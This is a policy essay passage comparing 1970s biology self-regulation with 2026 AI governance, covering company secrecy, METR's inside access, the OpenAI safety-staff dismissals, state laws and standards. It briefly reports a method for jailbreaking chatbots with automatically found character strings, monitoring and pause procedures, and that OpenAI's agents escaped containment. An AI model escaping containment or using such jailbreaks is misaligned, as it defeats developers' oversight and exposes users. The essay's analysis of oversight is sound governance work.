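Berg had another reason to doubt that scientists could repeat Asilomar. In the 1970s most recombinant DNA researchers were at public institutions and could speak without worrying about an employer's business. By 2008 many biologists worked for companies. He thought scientists and the public should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

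Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. Industry's share of the strongest models is probably higher still, because "notable" also includes weaker ones.

Companies also publish less than they used to about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2020 NeurIPS paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish some information relevant to safety, either because it might help malicious actors or because it was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

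The biologists of 1974 had to publish to get credit, but an AI company can profit from a new method without writing a paper, by selling access to the resulting model or using the model in its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI staff have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, outsiders would have neither a paper nor a product to examine.

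The best reply is that companies' employees are peers too, and that companies need them. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies then almost always became more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice partly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

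Employees can also act together. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Staff can put pressure on people whom no conference could reach, but in this case a large customer and the chance to take a competitor's place both pushed the other way.

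### Seeing inside the companies

With so little published, outsiders would depend on assessors whom the company lets in, and on employees who speak out, to detect a breach. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to own no shares in the company.

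METR used such access to review Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI might take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A conference reviewer could not have made that judgment from a published paper, and METR made it public even though doing so was against the interest of the company that had given it access.

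The public could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader conclusions. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy is sensible for that reason if faster progress is itself a danger, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more for any particular passage. METR was at least free to report that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

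*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written shortly before the arrangement began, argues that METR cannot restrain the company because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. A third reason is METR's close social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom work in the same building. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably treat some of these ties as conflicts of interest.

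The objection about authority is harder to answer. Stricter rules on friendships and offices could make the assessors more independent, though they would exclude some of the few people who understand frontier models. But such rules would not give assessors the legal right to enter a company, which bank examiners, whom Amodei has cited as a precedent, have with banks. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report, as biologists could embarrass a colleague in 1974, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

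### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may see more than any assessor, but their employer can fire them. News broke on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

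OpenAI and the three safety team members it fired give very different accounts of the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and added that "Talking to METR was my job." Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both explanations. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

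OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to punish employees who mishandle secrets, particularly when the secrets could help an attacker, and it may have good reasons not to discuss individual cases. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company. Even if the dismissals were fair, they may discourage other employees from warning outsiders, because those employees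 know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that people still disagree about why.

California's SB 53 prohibits large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not list outside evaluators or scientific societies among those recipients. A society that wanted to receive warnings would therefore have to tell employees what risk they were taking, or ask legislators to add it to the list.

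### Whether government will take over

The NIH took over with binding rules 23 months after the biologists' letter. On the same schedule, binding rules would follow the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in June 2028. Amodei proposes that the wait before a new model is used in research be measured in days, which suggests that a lot could change before June 2028.

AI also has no close equivalent of the NIH. Frontier developers fund their own work, so no grant agency can threaten to withhold their funding. Rules for them would have to come from legislation.

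Three US states have already passed laws on frontier AI. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

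These laws deal with the detection problem more directly than any society could, but they do much less to stop dangerous work. They mainly require developers to describe their precautions and report when something goes wrong, whereas the 1976 NIH guidelines banned some experiments. Amodei's outline would go further by giving the government power to block risky training. It would also let states set stricter rules than the federal ones and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

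The federal government's position has been inconsistent. It drew up the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, and agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But in September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that a body with enough power to enforce researchers' limits has enough power to press for looser ones, a problem the 1974 argument does not address.

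Microbiologists campaigned against legislation in the 1970s, but in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies have asked for common limits, and more than a thousand employees have asked the government for help. This difference is encouraging. The requests may partly reflect a wish to shape the rules before someone else does, but they still make it easier for legislators to act, because companies that have asked for limits cannot easily claim that all limits are unworkable.

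### What societies could still do

The case against scientific societies is weaker outside the few largest companies. Universities still produce methods that change what AI can do and how people can misuse it. At NeurIPS in 2022, researchers from Stanford and the University at Buffalo presented FlashAttention, which reorganised a central calculation in language models so that the chip moved less data. It made training GPT-2 about three times as fast as a common earlier implementation. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University showed how to automatically find strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, led commercial chatbots to answer it.

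Both groups published openly, and both papers had legitimate uses. The second paper also helped developers find a weakness. The researchers wanted their peers to read their work, so a conference could have set conditions on how they released it. Societies can influence a student who hopes to publish a method, but few have much to offer a company that wants to keep its method secret.

Companies also have an interest in conferences, which they sponsor, use for recruiting and send researchers who care about their standing. ICML's organisers have rejected hundreds of papers over broken rules. A conference could extend its rules beyond papers and let frontier developers exhibit or recruit only if they had published a safety framework and admitted outside assessors with a right to report. Organisers could check both conditions from public documents, without judging whether any particular model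 was dangerous.

A large company could probably do without an exhibition stand, and the conference would lose the fee for it. The rule would put more pressure on companies if several conferences adopted it together, since a company would then lose most of its contact with new graduates that year. The rule would also need the support of boards on which many members work for the companies concerned.

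Societies have so far preferred to issue statements. AAAI's March 2025 report recommended more research on safety and ethics but placed no obligations on its members. In April 2025, researchers from universities, governments and several leading AI companies met in Singapore, where ICLR was taking place, and agreed on the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities for funders and researchers. None of its signatories promised to stop or delay a project. Comparable statements from 2026 are hard to find, and the most prominent appeal of that year came from company employees rather than a society.

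A technical standard can do more, because a legislature or funder can later make it compulsory. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. About ten years later, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for building boilers. States gradually wrote it into law, which let inspectors close factories under a code the society could not enforce itself. American law now requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies where practical, and California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

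An AI standard could cover containment, as the Asilomar statement did. AI researchers might find it easier to agree on how to isolate a model in training than on how likely it is to cause a disaster. A standard could adopt details from OpenAI's new procedures. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A standard could set a time limit for each step, and an auditor could stage an incident to check that the limits are met.

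The comparison fails on containment, because biologists could use weakened bacteria, whereas AI developers want their models to be as capable as possible. The same skill that makes a model useful for finding security flaws may help it to escape, and OpenAI's agents did escape. A containment standard would therefore need regular revision as models improved, but societies usually write standards slowly. In 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that is also a major standards body, began work on a process for handling ethical concerns in system design, which it published as IEEE 7000 in 2021. OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 during that time.
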